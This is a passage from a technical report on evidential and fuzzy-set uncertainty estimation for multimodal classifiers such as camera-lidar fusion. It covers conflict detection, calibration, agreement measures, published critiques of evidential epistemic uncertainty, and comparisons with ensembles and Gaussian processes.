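| Aligned | 900 | 45 | 90 | 40.5 |
| Conflicting | 100 | 40 | 80 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 85 | 170 | 48.5 |

Withholding 170 decisions lowers the error rate from 8.5 per cent to 48.5/830, or about 5.8 per cent, but 133.5 of those 170 decisions would have been correct. Even a perfect conflict detector could only lower the error rate to 5 per cent, because 45 of the 85 errors were in aligned cases, which it would not flag.

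A score that targets errors directly could do better while withholding the same number of decisions. If it caught 60 per cent of the errors, 34 would remain among the 830 cases kept, an error rate of 4.1 per cent.

AUROC shows the same gap. The yes-or-no flag has an AUROC of 0.85 for detecting conflict, counting ties as half, but only 0.64 for predicting error, since it flags 43 per cent of the wrong predictions and 15 per cent of the correct ones.

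The benefit also depends on how often the inputs conflict. If they conflict in only 10 of the 1,000 cases, the same detector withholds 107 decisions and lowers the error rate from 5.4 to 5.1 per cent. Its AUROC for conflict is still 0.85, so a test set with conflicting inputs in half the cases can make a detector seem far more useful than it would be on the road.

A curve of accuracy against the share of cases kept shows this trade-off. The tester ranks the cases by uncertainty, removes the most uncertain ones first, and calculates the accuracy on the rest. In the example, accuracy is 91.5 per cent with all cases kept and 94.2 per cent with 83 per cent kept. A random ranking would leave accuracy at 91.5 per cent on average, while a perfect one would raise it to 100 per cent with 91.5 per cent of cases kept. Two methods can be compared fairly at the same share of cases kept, whereas the same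 vacuity threshold may keep a different share for each.

### Calibration under conflict

To calculate the expected calibration error, the tester groups predictions by stated probability, for example from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.9 to 1. For each group, the tester finds the gap between the average stated probability and the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each group.

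This average can hide a serious failure. Suppose the system in the example assigns a probability of 0.95 to every prediction. That matches its accuracy on aligned cases, but it is right on only 60 per cent of conflicting cases, a gap of 35 points. Over all 1,000 cases, the gap is only 3.5 points. The tester should therefore report calibration separately for conflicting cases.

The tester cannot use vacuity directly in this calculation, because it isn't a probability of error. The tester can instead use the expected probability of the predicted class, or use validation data to estimate how often predictions at each level of vacuity are wrong.

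The fusion rule that looks better can depend on whether we compare probabilities or vacuity. When the camera and lidar confidently disagree at the crossing, and each is right half the time, the ideal probability for each of their two classes is 0.5. Averaging gives each class 0.48, which is nearly right, but its vacuity doesn't reflect the conflict. Discounted fusion with λ = 1 does detect the conflict, but its probability of 0.37 is too low.

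### Agreement between modalities

Lu and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement between several raters. Here each modality's network counts as a rater. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of modalities that predict the same class, averaged over the cases. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each class's share of all the predictions. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

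Suppose the camera and lidar agree in 80 per cent of cases. If half of all their predictions are "pedestrian" and half are "cyclist", chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. If 90 per cent of the predictions are "pedestrian", chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11, although the sensors agree just as often.

Lu and colleagues reason that a reliable prediction should be accurate and supported by most modalities. But kappa ignores the label, so two networks that always make the same mistakes have a kappa of 1. High accuracy doesn't require a high kappa either. On Food101, six methods had accuracies between 92.4 and 93.1 per cent with kappas between −0.04 and 0.05. A likely reason is that the image network or the text network contributed very little on its own.

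A high kappa would be a bad sign on deliberately swapped cases, where every camera image of one class is paired with a lidar reading of another. Two perfect networks would never agree on these cases, so with ten equally common classes their kappa would be −0.11.

Lu and colleagues introduced multi-view agreement with ground truth, a measure that uses the label. A simple version is the average share of modalities that predict the correct class. It is 0.5 when the camera is right and the lidar is wrong, and 0 when both make the same mistake. Like the training losses, it still penalises a lidar network that correctly identifies a cyclist behind the labelled pedestrian.

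### Faults to look for in published tests

Many results come from small datasets of pre-extracted features, where another program has already converted each input into a list of numbers. Adding noise to those numbers does not show what mud on a lens would do, since the feature-extraction program might suppress or amplify the mud's effect. Small test sets also make close rankings unreliable, as with the room images in the Conflict benchmark.

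Swaps usually take their replacements from the training classes. The network recognises the replacement and assigns strong evidence to its class, which produces the confident disagreement that conflict measures handle best. On a real road, the lidar might instead detect an object from none of those classes, such as a shopping trolley. LUMA's eight unfamiliar classes could supply such replacements, and a thorough test would report results for both kinds.

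Another mistake is choosing a threshold, discount strength or stopping point by its result on the test set. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and chance moves each measured score by about 2 points in either direction. If these errors are independent, the best of the ten will look about 3 points better than it is.

The comparison may also leave out strong or simple alternatives. Bezirganyan and colleagues compared discounted fusion only with other evidential rules, and Tenali and colleagues compared their method only with fixed-weight versions of it. Both comparisons should include an ensemble of ordinary networks and report how much compute it uses. For conflict detection, a baseline that needs less compute is to check whether the modalities' top predictions differ. A degree of conflict or a fused vacuity justifies its added complexity only if it ranks cases better than this check.

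## What evidential uncertainty does and does not measure

An uncertainty score can do well in tests even if the usual explanation of what it measures is wrong. Researchers dispute the usual explanation of vacuity. Gao and colleagues write that vacuity is often synonymous with epistemic uncertainty, and that more data generally reduces epistemic uncertainty. If both claims are true, vacuity should shrink as the training set grows.

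A network's evidence is not a count, although the vacuity formula comes from counting. Suppose ten recordings contain exactly the same camera reading, and nine show a pedestrian and one shows a cyclist. If the counts serve as evidence, the evidence is (9, 1, 0) and the vacuity is 3/13, or 0.23. With 1,000 such recordings in the same proportions, the evidence is (900, 100, 0) and the vacuity falls to 0.003.

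### Why the loss ignores the size of the training set

The main objection is a short argument:

1. Training searches for the output with the lowest average loss.
2. For a given reading, the average loss depends on the proportions of the labels, not on how many there are.
3. The best output is therefore the same for 10 recordings as for 1,000 with the same proportions.
4. With unlimited data, the evidence approaches a value set by the loss and the weight of its penalty, or grows without limit if nothing restrains it.

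The expected cross-entropy shows how this works. If qₖ is the true probability of class k for a given reading, the average loss is

ψ(S) − Σₖ qₖψ(αₖ)

which does not contain the number of examples. It keeps falling as the network adds evidence in proportion to qₖ, so the ideal vacuity is zero for any sample size.

Now add a penalty with weight λ, equal to the KL divergence between the network's whole Dirichlet distribution and the uniform one. The logarithm of the density of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + qₖ/λ is Σₖ (qₖ/λ) log pₖ plus a constant, so the average loss can be rewritten as

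λ × KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1 + q/λ)) + constant

A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the best evidence for class k is qₖ/λ, and the total evidence is 1/λ. If λ were 1/27, the target for a clear pedestrian would be the camera's 27 units of evidence, whether the training set contained a thousand pedestrians or a million.

Most multimodal classifiers use Sensoy and colleagues' penalty, which leaves out the evidence for the true class. The table gives the vacuity of the best output under each loss for three classes, with a penalty weight of 1.

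| True class probabilities | No penalty | Penalty on all evidence | Penalty on wrong evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The last column shows that a strong penalty makes overlap between classes look like a lack of evidence. Since these values assume unlimited data, vacuity under the usual multimodal loss partly measures aleatoric uncertainty.

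### The published objections

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) sets two requirements for a loss. First, as the sample grows, the average uncertainty should never rise and should fall at some point. Second, with unlimited data, the predicted distribution should converge to the true class probabilities. The paper proves that a convex loss without a penalty fails the first requirement, because the best output puts all its mass on a single set of probabilities at every sample size. According to its theorems, a loss with a penalty fails the first requirement if the penalty's weight is too small and the second if it is too large.

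They also explain how the penalty differs from a Bayesian prior. A prior enters the calculation once for the whole dataset, so the data eventually outweigh it. Evidential training applies the penalty to every example, so more data does not reduce its influence.

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* reports an error in the 2022 proofs, which set the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point to zero instead of minus infinity. The penalty for such a distribution is infinite, so even a very small weight on the penalty prevents that distribution. The main conclusion still holds for the penalty on all evidence, because the best output under that penalty has the same spread at every sample size.

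The coin-tossing experiment in the 2022 paper by Bengs and colleagues supports their argument less well than their theory does. They measured uncertainty by entropy, on a scale from 0 to about 9.97. For a fair coin and a penalty weight of 0.1, the entropy fell from 7.38 after 10 tosses to 1.58 after 100,000. With a weight of 10, it fell from 9.96 to 4.87 over the same range. They emphasise that the distribution with the larger weight is still far from a single point, but the uncertainty fell steadily in both cases. The results depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by the weight. For example, 100 tosses with a weight of 0.1 and 10,000 tosses with a weight of 10 both give 6.53. This is what one would expect if the penalty had been applied once to the whole sample, like a prior. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty weight has a large and arbitrary influence, but it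 does not show that uncertainty is unaffected by sample size.

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* tests this more directly on real images. It first proves that several evidential methods with different motivations share the fixed target 1 + qₖ/λ. In its experiments, accuracy rose as networks were trained on larger datasets, but the average epistemic uncertainty on test images stayed nearly constant. Aleatoric uncertainty estimates changed with λ, although aleatoric uncertainty should depend only on the data.

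The theorem does not give the exact target for most multimodal classifiers. The paper analyses a version of Sensoy and colleagues' loss that penalises all the evidence, whereas the original form, as given by Yoon and Kim, exempts the true class from the penalty. But the argument about sample size applies to both versions.

### A reference distribution for epistemic uncertainty

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose a standard for an evidential network's epistemic uncertainty. If many ordinary networks are each trained on a separately collected training set of the same size, their predictions for a given reading will vary. The distribution of these predictions is the reference distribution, and an evidential network trained on only one of the sets should come close to it. Jürgens and colleagues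 do not treat the reference as the true epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on the type of network and how it is trained.

The log loss cannot identify this distribution, because it depends only on the expected probabilities. Dirichlet parameters of (28, 1, 1) and (280, 10, 10) give the same loss but vacuities of 0.1 and 0.01. The expected cross-entropy is lowest when the distribution has no spread. Jürgens and colleagues show that adding a penalty amounts to setting an uncertainty budget for the training data, whose size depends on λ.

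Their theorem about penalties is fairly weak because it proves only that some penalty weight and some input produce a mismatch with the reference distribution, which does not rule out a better weight. Their simulations add some support, using two classes, a single input variable, and a reference distribution estimated from 100 training sets. Without a penalty, the expected cross-entropy gave intervals that were much too narrow. A penalty weight of 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there was no training data. Weights between 0 and 0.5 all left a relatively large distance from the reference. With the log loss and no penalty, 40 runs on the same 1,000 examples produced very different amounts of evidence.

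### Whether a better loss could solve the problem

A loss for this purpose should have its lowest expected value when the network's output matches its actual uncertainty. For ordinary probabilities, losses with this property are called proper scoring rules. Under squared error, for example, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent minimizes her expected loss by reporting 70 per cent.

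The coin from the start of the report shows why this is difficult for a distribution over probabilities. Someone who knows the coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it both expect heads half the time, so any distribution they might report has the same expected loss for both. The same reports are therefore best for both people, and no loss can make the honest report the only best choice for each of them.

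Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, reach a similar conclusion for two broad groups of losses, which they note do not cover every possible loss. They attribute the problem to the data, which contain only labels, whereas a network would need samples of the class probabilities to learn a distribution over them. They conclude that learning such a distribution seems to require a Bayesian prior.

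A loss is weakly proper if no other report does better than the honest one. Their theorem, as stated in January 2023, says that no loss in the first group is even weakly proper, which is slightly too strong. With two classes, the squared error of the expected probability belongs to this group and is weakly proper. But it gives the same loss to every distribution with the same mean, so it still provides no reason to report the spread honestly.

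### Replies from defenders

One reply is to stop interpreting the uncertainty values literally and use them only to rank inputs. Jürgens and colleagues accept that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only relative uncertainty, and suggest that this explains why evidential methods perform well. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* compares these methods to energy-based detectors, which are trained to give familiar inputs a higher total score than unfamiliar ones.

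The comparison also explains why, on CIFAR-10, the detection of unfamiliar images improved as λ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001. At the lowest value, the target is 10,000 units of evidence for any familiar image, which leaves a vacuity of about 0.001 with ten classes. Tuning the network for detection may therefore make the vacuity even less meaningful as a number.

*Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, 2022) treats vacuity and epistemic uncertainty as separate measures, which avoids the dispute over the name. But in the graph experiments described earlier, vacuity needed a special training target on some datasets to detect unfamiliar inputs well.

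Evidential uncertainty may rank inputs poorly even if its values are not interpreted literally. With the usual penalty, a familiar figure that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist may have higher vacuity than a completely unfamiliar object. This could be why Yoon and Kim found that an ordinary evidential network gave overlapping scores to ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing.

Other replies change the objective or the way the network calculates evidence. A designer could make λ smaller as the dataset grows. With λ = 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, the total target evidence is N. But common and rare types of reading would then have the same target. Bengs and colleagues also object that the designer would again be setting the uncertainty from outside.

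Posterior networks calculate the evidence for a class as the number of training examples in that class multiplied by the estimated density of similar features. If the density stays the same, doubling the number of examples doubles the evidence. But the density is also learned, and the loss has the same fixed target, so training can cancel the increase. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* found nearly constant uncertainty for these networks too, and reported that their density estimates may work poorly even with a moderate number of features.

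Yoon and Kim report that the epistemic uncertainty of their 2025 flexible evidential network decreases with more data. But their loss does not contain the sample size either, and the output that minimizes it has no epistemic uncertainty, however small the dataset. The decrease therefore probably comes from limits on how closely the network can fit its training data. The result is useful if it holds on other datasets, but it addresses only the experimental objection, not the theoretical one.

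### Adding randomness to training

The most direct reply to the theoretical objection is to measure how much the predictions change when the training data change. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* proposes a method called bootstrap distillation:

1. Draw several random subsets of the training data.
2. Train an ordinary network on each subset.
3. Train one evidential network to output a Dirichlet distribution that matches the spread of their predictions.

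Suppose there are two classes, and three networks give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A Dirichlet distribution with the same mean and variance has a sum S of 6.9, which corresponds to a vacuity of 0.29. If the networks instead give 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72, S rises to 787 and the vacuity falls to 0.003. As more data bring the networks' predictions closer together, the evidential network's target also changes.

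This approach addresses the sample-size objection and approximates the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues. In the paper's experiments, the epistemic uncertainty behaved as it should, and the method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and errors. The approach relies on the networks making different predictions for unfamiliar inputs, but networks trained on different subsets of daylight recordings could still give the same wrong answer at night.

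By Young's argument, even a good method's uncertainty should fall only when the added data are relevant to the input.

### What fusion requires

An uncertainty ranking is often enough for a system with one modality. Many operations in multimodal systems require more than a ranking because these systems combine the amounts of evidence themselves.

| Operation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Withholding the most uncertain predictions of one modality | A ranking within that modality |
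| Choosing which cases to label by one network's vacuity | A ranking across those cases |
| Averaging the evidence | A common scale across modalities |
| Measuring the degree of conflict and discounting by it | Vacuities that are meaningful as numbers |
| Cumulative fusion and Dempster's rule | Evidence that behaves like counts from separate sources |

The example of the rescaled lidar network showed that multiplying one network's evidence by a constant can change the fused prediction without changing that network's ranking of cases.

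The degree of conflict also depends on the penalty weight λ. Suppose the camera and lidar networks both reach the target for the penalty on all evidence, and one clearly detects a pedestrian and the other a cyclist. With λ = 1, each has a single unit of evidence and their degree of conflict is only 0.02, compared with 0.46 for λ = 0.1 and 0.92 for λ = 0.01. In its strictest setting, discounted fusion would multiply each sensor's belief by 0.98, 0.54 or 0.08 respectively, although the sensor readings are the same in all three cases. A conflict threshold chosen for one penalty weight will not work for another.

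Learned trust avoids part of the problem because trust values come from labelled mistakes, but the fusion rule still depends on the vacuities of the discounted opinions. Converting one modality's vacuity into an error rate on validation data, as described earlier, only requires that errors become more frequent as vacuity rises.

Even if the evidence values were true counts of labelled examples, adding them would not be fully justified. The camera and lidar may provide separate information about the object ahead, but if both networks learned from the same 1,000 labelled recordings, cumulative fusion would count each recording twice and get a total of 2,000.

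### Ensembles and Gaussian processes

The table compares the cost of the main alternatives for each modality, using ten networks for the ensemble and for bootstrap distillation.

| Method | Networks to train | Network runs per case | Does uncertainty fall with more data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | The loss does not require it |
| Ensemble | 10 | 10 | Usually, as the networks converge |
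| Bootstrap distillation | 11 | 1 | Yes, in the published test |
| Gaussian process on learned features | 1, plus the process | 1, plus comparisons with stored points | Yes, for inputs near the data |
| Fuzzy-set network | 1, possibly retrained | 1 | The loss does not require it |

An ensemble measures how much several ordinary networks disagree. The main argument for evidential learning is the amount of computation an ensemble requires. With two modalities and ten networks for each, a vehicle would have to run twenty networks for every reading, but Gao and colleagues list ways to reduce the computation, such as removing redundant networks or having networks share layers.

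In the LUMA tests, the ensemble was more accurate than the evidential system but much worse at detecting unfamiliar classes, possibly because of how it was scored. By contrast, *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* found that ensembles distilled into a single network outperformed ordinary evidential networks at detecting both unfamiliar images and errors, especially on CIFAR-100. However, the CIFAR tests used only one modality, and neither comparison shows which method is better when two sensors confidently disagree.

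A Gaussian process predicts an output from its similarity to known examples. Jung and colleagues developed a multimodal version in 2022, before their neural process. The basic version for predicting a number shows how its uncertainty depends on the data. Suppose that the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, and that there are N training examples with identical inputs. If r is the correlation between the new input and those examples, the remaining variance is

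1 − r²N/(N + 1)

When the new input is the same as the old ones, r is 1, and the variance is 0.09 after 10 examples and 0.001 after 1,000. When r is 0.5, the variance never falls below 0.75, and when r is 0, it stays at 1. Vacuity would behave this way if it measured a lack of relevant data.

The result depends on a suitable measure of similarity, which is hard to define for images. The computation needed to train an exact Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of examples. Approximations reduce this computation by using a smaller set of representative points. In this basic version, the variance depends only on the inputs, so contradictory predictions from the camera and lidar do not raise it.

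### Fuzzy-set outputs

*Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict*, from May 2026, replaces evidence with fuzzy memberships. A membership is a number from 0 to 1 for how far a case belongs to a class, and the memberships need not add up to one. The method, R-FUML, calculates a credibility for each class:

credibility = ½ × (its membership + 1 − the largest other membership)

The uncertainty is the average entropy of these credibilities, scaled to between 0 and 1. Memberships of (1, 0, 0) give an uncertainty of 0, and memberships of (0, 0, 0) give 1. The conflict between two modalities is one minus the cosine similarity of their memberships.

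At the crossing, a camera with memberships of (1, 0, 0) and a lidar with (0, 1, 0) have a conflict of 1. Their fused memberships are (0.5, 0.5, 0), with an uncertainty of 0.94, so R-FUML flags confident disagreement, which averaging the evidence does not. But the fused uncertainty is also high, at 0.87, when both sensors give ambiguous memberships of (0.71, 0.71, 0). As with the evidential methods, a system needs the separate conflict score to distinguish the two cases.

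R-FUML gets its memberships by dividing the raw scores by their overall size and setting the negative ones to zero. This removes differences in scale between modalities, but it can also make a faint reading look as certain as a clear one, as dividing evidence by its total can. The loss doesn't include sample size either, so the objection about epistemic uncertainty still applies.

Its fusion weights also differ only moderately between modalities. Before normalisation, each weight is the exponential of (1 − uncertainty) × (1 − conflict), so it lies between 1 and 2.72. Even a very uncertain modality that contradicts all the others keeps at least 37 per cent of the highest modality's weight.

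R-FUML deals more directly with mismatched training data. It first trains a network until it overfits, then varies the learning rate in cycles and records the average loss for each modality of each case. Modalities with unusually high losses are probably mismatched, so the method reduces their weight and trains a new network from scratch. This addresses the earlier problem of penalising a lidar network for correctly identifying a cyclist behind the labelled pedestrian, but requires a second round of training.

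The table gives percentage accuracies on inputs without added conflict. FUML is an earlier fuzzy-set method from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, and DCP-CG is a multi-view method that does not report uncertainty.

| Dataset | Xu and colleagues' averaging | DCP-CG | FUML | R-FUML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandWritten | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Scene15 | 76.2 | 77.8 | 79.4 | 79.5 |
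| LandUse | 60.1 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Leaves | 92.5 | 98.2 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| PIE | 94.7 | 90.6 | 96.2 | 95.7 |

The fuzzy methods were more accurate than averaging on all five datasets. On LandUse, however, DCP-CG achieved most of this gain without fuzzy sets, so the output representation may not be the main reason for the gain.

R-FUML's advantage over FUML appears when many cases conflict. When 60 per cent of the cases in both training and testing had mismatched modalities, R-FUML's accuracy on HandWritten fell by 6.8 points to 92.3 per cent, while FUML's fell by 10.1 points to 89.1 per cent. R-FUML also led the next best method by 2.1 points on Scene15 and 3.3 points on LandUse. The comparison includes neither an ensemble nor a Gaussian process. Accuracy alone also cannot show whether the fuzzy uncertainty predicts errors better than vacuity does.
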